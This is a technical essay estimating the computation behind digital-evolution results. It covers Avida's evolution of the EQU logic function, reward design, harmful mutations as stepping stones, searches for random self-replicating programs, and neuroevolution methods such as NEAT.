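EQU seems to evolve much faster when resources are limited. In the 2003 experiment, the strings that organisms worked on never ran out. Ofria later repeated it with a limited supply for each function, so an organism gained less from a function when many others were using the same supply. According to Discover, all the trials evolved EQU and took only a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that this was because several kinds of organism could now coexist, each specialising in a few functions, whereas previously one type had taken over.

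"A fifth" is at most 20,000 updates, whether it refers to the full run or to the average time to EQU. With the same population size, that is at most 2.2 × 10^9 virtual instructions per success, less than a tenth of the 2003 figure. "A fifth" comes from a magazine's summary of an experiment, so I would put much less weight on it than on the 2003 paper.

### Processor time, then and now

Lenski and colleagues used a cluster with 64 processors, enough to give each of the 50 populations its own. The best available figure for Avida's speed comes from the 2009 chapter, where Ofria and colleagues state that a desktop computer of the time could run a population of 10,000 for 20,000 generations in a day. That is 200 million births a day, or about 2,300 a second.

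At this speed, the 57 million births of a 2003 run would take about seven hours. All 50 runs would take two weeks on one processor, or about 15 hours for each population that evolved EQU.

Converting this to machine operations requires assuming a clock speed and a number of virtual instructions per birth. At around 3 billion cycles per second, typical of a desktop of that period, one birth took about 1.3 million cycles. If the organisms needed 189 virtual instructions per birth, like the 2003 ancestor, each instruction took about 6,900 cycles. If they needed 1,000, each took about 1,300. Tierra used up to 6,000 cycles per virtual instruction on a 1990 laptop, so the two systems probably had similar overheads. Avida's overhead includes allocating turns, checking outputs against the rewarded functions and recording data.

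| | At 1,300 cycles per virtual instruction | At 6,900 cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 1.4 × 10^13 cycles | 7.4 × 10^13 cycles |
| Per success | 3 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Case study, up to EQU | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 |

These estimates are accurate to within about a factor of ten. A processor can complete more than one operation per cycle, so the number of machine operations could be somewhat higher than the number of cycles.

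Single processors have become faster since 2009, but Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, still use the figure of 200 million births a day for Avida on one processor and expect little improvement in such processors in the foreseeable future. They compare this with the *E. coli* experiment that Lenski began in 1988, in which each flask has an effective population of about 30 million and goes through six doublings a day, or about 180 million births. Avida has a similar number of births a day despite its far smaller populations because its generations are far shorter.

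More elaborate organisms also offset some of the gains from hardware. *Profiling Foundations for Scalable Digital Evolution Methods* (2020) notes that programs that interact more with each other and their environment need more processor time per birth, which limits one processor to smaller experiments.

The largest increases in speed have come from hardware built for AI. Moreno and colleagues used the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with 850,000 small processors, each with its own memory. Each processor evolves a small group of agents and exchanges some of them with the processors next to it. In benchmarks, run partly on the chip and partly on an emulator, the system reached over a million generations a minute, with populations of up to 16 million. If both figures held at once, that would be about 2 × 10^16 births a day, around 100 million times as many as Avida on one processor.

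The number of processors accounts for a factor of 850,000 of this. The remaining factor of about 135 is the difference in births per processor. The wafer runs minimal test agents, while Avida's programs have to execute a couple of hundred instructions to copy themselves, so a birth on the wafer takes much less work than a birth in Avida. Evolving EQU on such a chip would mean fitting Avida's virtual computers into processors with very little memory.

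Even then, the chip would mostly allow more or larger populations. With a population of 3,600, there is very little work to divide among 850,000 processors, and each generation still has to wait for the one before it. The 2003 experiment would suit the chip in one respect, because its populations are independent and can all run at the same time. This would shorten the wait for a success without changing the number of virtual instructions per success.

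Researchers would also need a family tree to trace a function like EQU back through its intermediate steps, and on such a chip they can only estimate one. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to build such trees from the output of wafer-scale runs.

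## Why simpler rewarded functions were needed

The 2003 Avida runs used about 2.3 × 10^10 virtual instructions for each population that evolved EQU. In those runs, organisms also earned processor time for performing eight simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues measured how much those eight rewards mattered by changing which functions were rewarded and keeping everything else the same.

### Removing rewards

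None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tested about three quarters more genotypes on average than the populations with the full set of rewards.

The team also tried withholding the reward for only one or two of the simpler functions. They evolved ten populations in each of the 36 possible environments, 8 with one function unrewarded and 28 with two. EQU appeared in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once in every environment. Populations could evolve EQU by another route even without a reward for XOR, which is one NAND operation away from EQU.

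| Functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU | Virtual instructions per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) | 2.3 × 10^10 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) | 3.1 × 10^10 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | probably over 1.9 × 10^11 |

Chance would produce a difference as large as that between 46% and 34% about one time in thirteen. Losing one or two rewards may therefore have made EQU slightly harder to evolve, or it may have made no difference.

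The number of instructions per success in the last row can't be calculated directly, because all 50 runs failed. If the true success rate had been 5.8% or higher, 50 failures in a row would have happened less than one time in 20. At a rate below 5.8%, each success would take more than 1.9 × 10^11 virtual instructions, at least eight times as many as with the full set. The 50 failures don't justify a higher minimum, but the mutation rate gives reason to think the real figure is far higher.

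### How long a run waits for a mutation

Suppose an organism would gain a function if one particular instruction changed into another particular instruction. The chance of an error at that position is 0.0025 per copy, and an error is equally likely to produce any of the 25 other instructions. The chance of the right change is therefore 0.0025 / 25, or 10^-4 per copy.

A population of 3,600 that reproduces at the ancestor's pace has about 5.7 × 10^7 births in a run, so one particular change should occur about 5,700 times. Two particular changes occur in the same copy with probability 10^-8, so a run should produce the pair about 0.57 times on average, and a little under half of runs would produce it at least once. Three particular changes in the same copy should occur once in about 17,500 runs.

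This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every birth starts from a genome in which the changes would work. That is generous, because at most times only part of the population has such a genome.
- Births continue at the ancestor's pace for the whole run, although evolved organisms can be faster or slower.
- Only single replaced instructions count. Insertions, deletions and duplications provide other ways to reach the same function.
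- All the changes happen in one copy. This is too strict when the intermediate steps do no harm.

The last assumption matters most. A mutation with no effect on fitness can persist and spread by chance before the next one occurs. If a position in the genome has no effect on fitness, copying errors randomize it within about 400 generations, leaving it equally likely to hold any of the 26 instructions. On average, one organism in 26 then has the required instruction there, and one in 26 × 26 has the required instructions at two such positions. The table compares the two cases.

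| Particular changes needed | Expected births per run, all changes in one copy | Expected births per run, each change harmless by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,700 | 2.2 million |
| 2 | 0.57 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 6 × 10^-13 | 5 |
| 16 | 6 × 10^-57 | 1 × 10^-15 |

The last column is an average over many runs. Relatives inherit the same mutations, so the births come in clusters, and a typical run has a smaller chance than the average suggests. Even so, drift lets a run reach about five particular changes instead of about two.

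EQU needs at least 16 changes to the ancestor, so a run has roughly one chance in 10^15 of drifting to any particular program that many changes away. Many programs perform EQU, because the same code can sit in different parts of the genome or use different registers, and longer versions also work. Nobody has counted these programs, so this estimate doesn't give the odds of evolving EQU when it is the only rewarded function. But a run could expect to find one only if about 10^15 of them were as easy to reach as the one in the estimate. The EQU-only populations also tended to have smaller genomes, which left less unused code for such a program to form in.

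When the simpler functions are rewarded, an organism that performs NOT gets twice the processor time, so its descendants take over the population. The search for the next function then starts from thousands of organisms that can already perform NOT. The total waiting time is the sum of the waiting times for each function, whereas without the rewards it depends on the product of their probabilities.

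Rewarding simpler functions makes a complex one easier to find, much as a combination lock is easier to open if each dial clicks at its correct setting. A lock with 16 dials and 26 settings on each has about 4 × 10^22 combinations, but with the clicks, opening it takes at most 16 × 26 = 416 tries. Avida gives less feedback than the clicking lock, because an organism gets no reward until a whole function works, and even the simplest function takes more than one change to the ancestor. But each function is close enough to some earlier one that a run has a fair chance of finding it, and the functions can evolve in many different orders.

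### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

The calculation so far leaves out mutations that lower fitness, but in three of the 23 successful populations the first organism to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Selection takes time to remove such mutations. If an organism reproduces at a fraction w of its rivals' rate, its line has an average of w / (1 − w) further births before it dies out. That is one birth at half its rivals' rate and about 32 at 97%.

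A particular harmful mutation should occur about 5,700 times in a run. If it halves fitness, the right second mutation follows it about 0.57 times per run. This only doubles the chance of getting both changes, because they can also occur in the same copy. If it lowers fitness by 3%, the second mutation follows about 18 times. Mildly harmful steps are therefore hardly an obstacle, but a run can get past a severely harmful one only occasionally. For a mutation as harmful as the one that destroyed NAND in the case study, the formula gives about two carriers in total, which matches the case study.

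In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested whether populations need harmful mutations or only sometimes pass through them. They prevented harmful mutations altogether, which biologists can't do with living organisms. Populations reached significantly higher fitness in the long run when harmful mutations could occur.

*On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert 2010), the dissertation behind this work, describes how Avida removed harmful mutations. Before each mutated offspring entered the population, Avida ran it on a separate test processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, Avida undid it. In some treatments, Avida then drew a new mutation, up to a hundred times, until it found one of a permitted kind.

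Undoing mutations lowers the mutation rate, which could slow evolution by itself. Replacing them keeps the rate constant but produces more lethal mutations, so Covert added a treatment that replaced lethal mutations as well. In two further treatments, he left alone any mutation that lowered fitness by less than 1%, since selection has little effect on them.

Each treatment had 50 populations of 10,000 organisms, with genomes fixed at 50 instructions. The populations evolved for 250,000 updates, or about 45,000 generations. Median final fitness was significantly lower under all five ways of blocking harmful mutations than in the unrestricted populations. However, every treatment included at least one population that did as well as the best unrestricted ones. Routes made entirely of neutral and helpful steps therefore exist, but populations found them less often.

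Neutral mutations, which leave fitness unchanged, mattered too. Blocking them alone significantly reduced fitness in three of five treatments. When Covert blocked both neutral and harmful mutations, leaving only beneficial ones, populations hardly adapted. These results are evidence against treating evolution as a procedure that accepts only improvements.

Covert then looked at the harmful mutations that occurred along the winning lineages of the 50 unrestricted populations. Of 22,263 mutations, 1,746 were harmful when they appeared, and 626 of these lowered fitness by more than 1%. In 106 cases, a later mutation made the harmful one beneficial, leaving the organism fitter with both than it had been before either. Only 36 of the 106 were still present at the end.

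In a later post about the published work, Covert also counted 36 such mutations and reported that only 11 had been necessary for their population's continued evolution. The 50 populations of 10,000 organisms each ran for about 45,000 generations, roughly 20 billion births in total, so a necessary harmful mutation occurred about once in two billion births.

One lineage in the dissertation shows how a harmful mutation can help EQU evolve. Its organisms had evolved a shortcut in their copying loop that saved a little time, and this genotype was highly successful. But the shortcut made EQU difficult, if not impossible, to evolve. The mutation that replaced it was harmful because it slowed copying, but it allowed the lineage to evolve EQU, whose reward far outweighed the time the shortcut had saved.

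Covert and colleagues found that a much higher or much lower mutation rate reduced or removed the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. Sexual recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents, did not remove it. This was not obvious beforehand, because Lenski and colleagues had pointed out that asexual organisms pass on a useful pair of mutations intact even when each is harmful by itself, whereas sex might speed up the evolution of complex features by combining functions from separate lineages.

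Harmful mutations can also become helpful outside Avida. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated an evolving population of RNA molecules that reproduced asexually. Initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as helpful ones without holding back progress, partly because many became helpful before they spread through the population.

### Parasites in place of graded rewards

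Simpler functions can be useful even when harder ones don't earn larger rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave Avida organisms a single type of resource, which the organisms needed to reproduce. An organism could obtain it by performing any one of the nine logic functions, and harder functions earned no more than easy ones. The ancestor could perform only NOT.

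The team also introduced parasites, digital organisms that reproduced inside others, into half of the populations. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. After 500,000 updates, 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites had evolved EQU, compared with none of the 50 without them.

An organism that performs a function no parasite has evolved is safe from infection. At first that function was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT. Parasites soon evolved to perform it too, but they kept their earlier functions, so individual parasites often performed four or five. Hosts mostly performed one, since each extra function would have exposed them to more parasites. When a host lineage went back to a simple function, it usually met parasites that could still perform it, and the functions that remained safe were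 increasingly the difficult ones.

Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the process:

- In one test they let only a single resistant host and a single matching parasite survive each round, which eliminated the variety of parasites. Hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.
- They also kept the mix of parasites fixed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. Hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites but less so than hosts whose parasites could respond to them.
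- When they removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites.

Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone.

Parasites thus had part of the effect that the scale of rewards had in 2003, but the runs took more computation. A population of up to 14,400 hosts over 500,000 updates executes up to 2.2 × 10^11 virtual instructions, 20 times as many as a 2003 run. With 17 of 50 runs successful, that is up to 6.4 × 10^11 instructions per success, about 27 times the 2003 figure. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments also differed in other settings and all runs continued after EQU had appeared.

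Here too, each of the nine functions provided food, so the population could live on an easy function until it found a harder one. The parasites only added selection pressure to move on to harder functions.

Parasites make it dangerous for an organism to perform a common function, and the limited resources in Ofria's repeat of the 2003 experiment made doing so less rewarding. Both effects keep the population more varied, which provides more starting points for evolving the next function.

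### How large the rewards must be

The size of a reward also matters. Nelson and Sanford (2011) varied how much a logic function added to an Avida organism's fitness in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. When the advantage was about 7.5% or less, no new functions evolved. At about 20%, roughly half of the functions evolved. By comparison, the smallest reward in the 2003 experiment doubled processor time.

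Copying errors partly explain why simpler rewarded functions were needed. If a function depends on 35 instructions, as EQU did in the first program to perform it in the case study, about 8% of copies lose at least one of them at the 2003 error rate. Unless the function raises reproduction by more than about 9%, copying errors remove it faster than selection can spread it. Harder functions usually depend on more instructions, so they need larger rewards to remain in the population. Nelson and Sanford's default mutation rate was more than twice that of 2003, which would have raised the threshold, so their figures don't transfer directly to the earlier experiment.

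They presented the result as a criticism of the very large rewards in earlier Avida work. The criticism is partly fair, because the 2003 success rate was obtained with a particular set of generous rewards. With smaller rewards, EQU would have taken more computation to evolve or might never have evolved.

### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

The Avida results drew a sharper objection from supporters of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things could only have come from a designer. The biochemist Michael Behe had called a system irreducibly complex if removing any one part stops it from working, and argued that natural selection could not build such systems directly. The first EQU program in the case study fits his definition because each of its 35 instructions was essential.

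*Evolving Complex Stuff* (Hoppe, 2004) collects the responses. Behe said the project had "precious little real biology" in it. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, argued that the programmers had built in what they thought evolution needed. He thought the experiment assumed the point in dispute, that complex systems can be assembled from simpler systems that are each useful.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature, EQU, that could build on simpler useful ones. They replied that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved when they removed the simpler rewards. Hoppe adds that in any experiment, researchers set up the conditions their hypothesis calls for and check whether the predicted result follows, using controls for comparison.

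In Avida, selection produced 23 irreducibly complex systems, which is a good reply to the claim that it can't produce them. It doesn't address Dembski's other point, which is about living cells. Running Avida can't show whether the complicated parts of cells had useful simpler forms.

The team did not tailor the list of rewards very closely to EQU. It covers every logic function of one or two inputs except ECHO, which returns its input unchanged and needs no NAND. The 36 environments with missing rewards also show that EQU could evolve without rewards for all the other functions on the list.

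The objection is stronger as a point about cost, because the count of 2.3 × 10^10 virtual instructions doesn't include the work of designing the rewards. The team chose a family of tasks in which the answer to one is often a component of another, and they scaled the rewards to difficulties they already knew. Ewert, Dembski and Marks later made a related point by giving the same rewards to a simple hill-climbing program.

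Without rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, an experimenter would have needed about a third more virtual instructions per success. Without any of the eight, the number needed rose at least eightfold and, by the arithmetic above, probably by many orders of magnitude. Lenski and colleagues did not test populations with one to five simpler rewards, so they did not find out how many of the eight a population could do without.

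For logic functions, it was easy to choose which simpler ones to reward, because a short table lists all of them and a computer can find the smallest NAND circuit for each. Shulman and Bostrom suggested saving computation in evolving intelligence by, among other things, rewarding it directly and setting tasks of increasing difficulty. In Avida, the target function evolved only when simpler functions were rewarded too. To get the same saving for intelligence, an engineer would need to know which simpler abilities lead to it, and that is part of the understanding that Allen and Greaves expected to develop slowly.

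## The cost of the first self-replicating program

Besides rewarding simpler functions, Avida's designers wrote the first organism by hand, in a language that lets programs survive mutation. Ray did the same for Tierra. One way to measure this contribution is to estimate how long a computer would take to find a self-replicating program by chance.

### Random search in Avida's language

Avida runs start from a working organism partly because, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), Avida's designers didn't expect a self-replicating program to arise by chance. One of the standard hand-written ancestors has 15 instructions, and a random generator would produce that exact program once in about 1.7 × 10^21 tries. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, calculated that a thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000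 years to find it.

The calculation assumes that only one program of that length can replicate. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random 15-instruction programs and found 58 that could. To count, a program had to divide within a lifespan of 20 executed instructions per instruction in its genome, and its offspring had to be able to replicate too. Many failed the second requirement.

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested every possible program of eight instructions. Of these 26^8 (about 209 billion) programs, 914 replicate. They also tested all eight billion programs of seven instructions and found no replicators. Adami and LaBar had already ruled out replicators of five or six instructions.

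| Program length | Programs tested | Replicators | Tries per replicator | Virtual instructions per replicator, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 7 | all 8.4 × 10^9 | 0 | | |
| 8 | all 2.1 × 10^11 | 914 | 228 million | 3.7 × 10^10 |
| 15 | 10^9 | 58 | 17 million | 5.2 × 10^9 |
| 30 | 10^9 | 106 | 9.4 million | 5.7 × 10^9 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^8 | 17 | 18 million | 3.5 × 10^10 |

The last column assumes that every program runs to its lifespan limit, which should be nearly right, since almost all of them never divide.

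The odds that a program can copy itself depend on how many of its instructions have to be right, so longer replicators are not rarer. Replicators of length 8 are as rare as if 5.9 of their instructions had to be exactly right, and those of length 30 as if 4.9 did. Adami and LaBar explain that the working part can be in more positions in a longer program. But very long programs are more likely to contain an instruction that breaks the copying, which has the opposite effect.

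At length 15, a random search would therefore have found a replicator after executing about 5 × 10^9 virtual instructions, half as many as in a single 2003 Avida run. With the overheads estimated earlier for Avida, this would take between 40 minutes and three and a half hours on a 2009 desktop computer. The estimate applies to the instruction set of recent Avida versions. The standard set has changed since 1993, and replicators may have been rarer in older ones.

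A replicator found by chance may also be a poor ancestor. C G and colleagues started ten populations from each of the 914 programs and let them evolve for 20,000 updates with rewards for the usual nine logic functions. The programs fall into two types that copy themselves in different ways, and single mutations can't turn one type into the other without passing through programs that can't replicate. Only the more common type, about three quarters of the total, evolved any logic functions. A search for an ancestor of this type would take about a third more tries than a search for any replicator.

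Selection can also help choose among self-replicating programs. C G and colleagues started 200 populations, each with ten copies of each of the 914 programs, and descendants of just three programs won in 131 of them. These three were among the fastest replicators and belonged to the type that evolves new functions.

### Why biased sampling finds replicators sooner

The chance of generating a particular program is the product of the chances of its instructions, so a generator that favours useful instructions tends to produce replicators sooner. All 914 replicators contain the three instructions that allocate memory for an offspring, copy an instruction and divide off the result. A generator could pick each of these with probability 1/10 instead of 1/26 and divide the remaining 7/10 equally among the other 23 instructions. For an eight-instruction program that contains each of the three once,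 those three positions raise the probability by a factor of 17.6 and the other five lower it by a factor of 3.2, so the program becomes about 5.5 times more likely.

Adami and LaBar then drew another billion programs of length 15, using the frequencies of all 26 instructions in the 58 replicators they had found. This sample contained 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many as before. One in 69,000 programs replicated, so finding a replicator took at most about 2 × 10^7 virtual instructions.

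That figure excludes the earlier search of a billion programs used to learn the frequencies. Someone who understands the language could guess some of the frequencies without a search.

### Replicators from a soup of random programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random programs, with no ancestor or fitness function. Their main language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two heads along a tape, add one to or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and mark the ends of a loop. BFF has no instruction for dividing or for allocating memory.

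The computer joins two randomly chosen 64-byte programs end to end, runs the result as one program, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the population, called the soup. Programs can overwrite themselves and their neighbours while running. A program that copies itself over its neighbour then occupies two places in the soup, so it spreads. In one such program, a loop copies a byte, moves the read and write heads in opposite directions and repeats. The loop writes the copy backwards, but the copy works because the program reads the same in both directions.

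The soup had 2^17, or 131,072, programs, and each interaction could last at most 2^13, or 8,192, steps. Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interactions. If each program takes part in one interaction per epoch, the upper bound is:

- 65,536 interactions × 8,192 steps × 16,000 epochs, or about 8.6 × 10^12 steps per run
- 2.1 × 10^13 steps per successful run, after dividing by 0.4

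This is about 900 times as much computation per success as EQU took in Avida, but the real number is probably much lower. A program without a working loop ends after at most 128 steps, and if every program ended this way, a run would take only 1.3 × 10^11 steps. Many of these steps also just skip bytes that are not instructions.

The team argued that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and that random initialization and mutation played a small part. Replicators took over in three of 1,000 short runs, each lasting 128 epochs. When the team planted one hand-written replicator in the soup, it took over in 22% of runs of that length, so few of the random soups can have contained a good replicator from the start. Replicators also took over in about half of the long runs without mutation.

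Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2024 study, reached a different conclusion in *BFF*. The 2024 study could detect replicators only after they had taken over the soup, but the new one tests individual programs. In a variant of BFF with a simpler copying instruction, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or five million programs tested, since each interaction changes two. The study compared this with two kinds of random search, one that generated entirely new programs and one that kept the same programs and changed 1% of their bytes at a time, close to the rate of change in the soup.

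| How the search chooses bytes | Programs tested, all new | Programs tested, 1% of bytes changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 256 values equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 | 4.4 × 10^8 |
| Frequencies the soup wrote just before a takeover | 1.7 × 10^6 | 1.9 × 10^7 |
| Half of all bytes are instructions | 4.5 × 10^5 | 4.1 × 10^6 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 9.4 × 10^4 | 9.9 × 10^5 |

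The value 64 helps because a program has 64 bytes. If the heads start 64 positions apart, a copied byte goes to the matching position in the neighbouring program.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that well-tuned random mutation is at least as good as interaction at finding replicators. Their figures support this, but the result depends heavily on the tuning. Uniform random changes needed almost 90 times as many programs as the soup. At a similar rate of change, mutation did better than the soup only when the researchers specified which bytes were instructions.

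Counting programs also favors random search, because the test runs each program about 45 times, in nine chains of five. The 94,000 programs in the best case would need about 4 million runs, compared with 2.5 million interactions in the soup. A quick first check could discard most random programs and restore random search's advantage, so the number of programs alone doesn't show which method needs less computation.

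Replicators also appear more easily than they take over. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from assembling longer strings out of pieces they had already copied, replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer spread through the soup.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled 32 grids with a total of 2^19 random programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave the programs in each grid the task of computing a particular polynomial. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting from 0.3 to 1, but the program still had to copy itself. Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and compute their grid's polynomial.

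Testing alone can take up to 8 × 10^14 instructions per run, with three inputs and up to 512 instructions per input. That is far more than an Avida run uses, though the tasks differ and the actual count may be well below this limit. Populations that worked on one hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. They succeeded when their programs could occasionally interact with programs in grids with easier polynomials, so these runs still needed stepping stones even though they started without an ancestor.

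### Changing the language

How soon replicators appear depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried versions of Forth, a language that stores its working values in a stack. One version had a single instruction that copied itself into the neighbouring program when the stack was empty, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In another, all the code shared a single tape of 65,536 bytes, and good replicators appeared after about 180 billion instructions, which took one minute on the team's machine.

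SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, never produced a replicator. The shortest replicator the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but the soup remained random after billions of executions. In both versions, a hand-written replicator placed in the soup often took over quickly, so these languages can support replicators, but random programs are very unlikely to contain one.

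The Z80 has an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and programs that used it came to dominate reliably. When Cicala and colleagues removed it and its close relatives, programs evolved that instead looped over an instruction that copies one byte at a time, but these took much longer to spread. Without the polynomial tasks to speed it up, their spread was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

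After replication starts, the programming language also affects what can evolve. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, ran redcode, the language of Core War, on Avida. More than 99.7% of mutations to executed code were harmful. None of 100 populations had a helpful mutation after the first 70 generations, although all ran for at least 2,000 generations.

The researchers then compared five versions of Avida's own language, giving each 100 populations and the same 5.4 × 10^9 virtual instructions per run. Populations adapted poorly without the markers that programs use to find places in their own code. They also adapted less well with an enlarged set of 84 instructions, which the researchers attribute to a lower rate of helpful mutations when there are more instructions to choose from.

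How markers match also had a large effect. In the standard language, a search looks for the complementary pattern, and within 2,000 updates 44.5% of populations adopted a shortcut for measuring genome length. The shortcut saved time but broke when the genome changed length, which made it hard to add new functions. When the search looked for the identical pattern instead, only 3% of populations adopted the shortcut in that time. The comparison used fitness, so it doesn't show which functions each language made easier to evolve.

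In *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, Bryson and Ofria changed Avida's language step by step and tested each version in seven environments, with 200 populations in each. One environment rewarded 77 logic functions of up to three inputs. In the median population, the average organism performed 18% of them with the default language. Allowing several markers to specify an instruction's inputs and output separately raised this to 51%. Further changes, including separate instructions for reading and writing, raised it to 68%, or about 52 functions compared with 14 originally, with the same number of virtual instructions.

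Separating reading from writing also helped populations produce the Fibonacci sequence, but their success at sorting ten numbers, already low, fell to zero. Adding registers made little difference in most environments.

### How much of the designers' work the counts leave out

In Avida, the hand-written ancestor accounts for little of the missing computation. Adding a random search for a 15-instruction replicator would raise the 2.3 × 10^10 virtual instructions per EQU success by less than a quarter. This figure can't be applied directly to Tierra, which uses a different language.

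The programming language makes a larger difference to the cost of the first replicator. Avida has single instructions for allocating memory and for dividing off an offspring, and it protects each organism's memory from its neighbours. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this with cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one simple rule, where the replicator has to contain the machinery for building its copy.

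Nobody has let a computer search for a good language from scratch, so the total computation required is unknown. Bryson and Ofria's tests give an idea of the scale. Getting from the default language to the one that reached 68% involved 17 versions, each tested with 1,400 populations that ran 1.08 × 10^10 virtual instructions apiece. The total is about 2.6 × 10^14 instructions, or 11,000 times as many as an EQU success takes. A search aimed only at logic functions would have needed fewer populations, but the total doesn't include the work of choosing which 17 versions to try.

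## Neuroevolution: the cost of evolving neural networks

An organism in Tierra or Avida has to contain the code that copies it, and mutations can break that code. In neuroevolution, the experimenter's program copies the genomes. The search doesn't have to start from a replicator, and nearly all of its computation goes into testing networks on a task.

### How a network evolves

The units of a neural network pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The weights largely determine what the network does, so evolving a network usually means searching for good weights.

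A genome contains the information needed to build a neural network. A direct encoding lists the network's weights, and sometimes its connections. In an indirect encoding, one instruction can produce many parts of the network. To evaluate a genome, the computer builds the network and lets it attempt the task. In a video game, the network repeatedly receives the screen image and picks a joystick move until the game ends, and the final score is its fitness. The genomes with the best scores become parents, and mutation adds small random numbers to copies of their weights.

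In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues deliberately used a very simple form of neuroevolution known as a genetic algorithm. For video games, each generation had about 1,000 networks with over four million weights each, and the best 20 became parents. The algorithm made each new network by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding a random number to each weight. It also carried one unchanged copy of the best network into the next generation.

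### Simulated creatures and balancing poles

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures built from jointed blocks, along with the networks that controlled their movement. His encoding was indirect, so one description of a leg could produce several legs, each with its own control circuit. He simulated each creature in a physical world for perhaps 10 seconds and assigned its fitness using a measure such as swimming speed.

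In Sims's experiments, a run of 100 generations with 300 creatures took around three hours on a supercomputer with 32 processors. That is at most 30,000 tests and 96 processor-hours, or about 12 seconds of processor time per test, most of it used to simulate the physics. Sims displayed the most successful creatures from many separate evolutions, so 30,000 tests understates the computation behind each one. He warned that creatures would evolve to exploit any error in the simulated physics that gave them free energy. A less accurate simulation therefore saves computation but risks selecting creatures that exploit its errors.

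In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a network's structure as well as its weights. The first networks have inputs connected directly to outputs, and mutations add connections and units. A new unit usually lowers fitness at first, much like the harmful mutations that served as stepping stones in Avida. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species, which gives evolution time to tune the weights of a new structure.

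The task was to balance two poles of different lengths, hinged to the same cart, by pushing the cart along a short track. To succeed, a network had to keep both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. In the harder version, the network didn't receive the speeds of the cart and poles, so it had to estimate them from successive positions. The table gives the average number of networks tested before one succeeded.

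| Method | With speeds | Without speeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary programming (mutation only) | 307,200 | |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 80,000 | |
| Cellular encoding (evolves structure) | | 840,000 |
| SANE (evolves units, then assembles networks) | 12,600 | |
| ESP (an improved SANE) | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

The number of tests fell 85-fold on the easier task and 25-fold on the harder one, and all of these methods relied on random variation and selection. The two columns use different fitness functions, so the difference between them doesn't measure exactly how much harder the second task is. Each test also counts as one, whether the network drops the poles immediately or balances them for half an hour.

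Stanley and Miikkulainen then removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier task. Their averages leave out failed runs, each of which tested 150,000 networks over 1,000 generations. The last column includes these runs.

| Version of NEAT | Tests in successful runs | Runs that failed | Tests per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |
| No crossover (no mixing of two parents' genes) | 5,557 | 0 | 5,557 |
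| Random structures at the start | 23,033 | 5% | 31,000 |
| No species, random structures at the start | 25,600 | 25% | 76,000 |
| Fixed structure with 10 hidden units | 30,239 | 80% | 630,000 |

The complete version needed at most four hidden units, which are the units between the inputs and the outputs. Fixing the number at 10 made the search take about 175 times as much computation. That ratio is imprecise because it depends on 20 runs, 16 of which failed.

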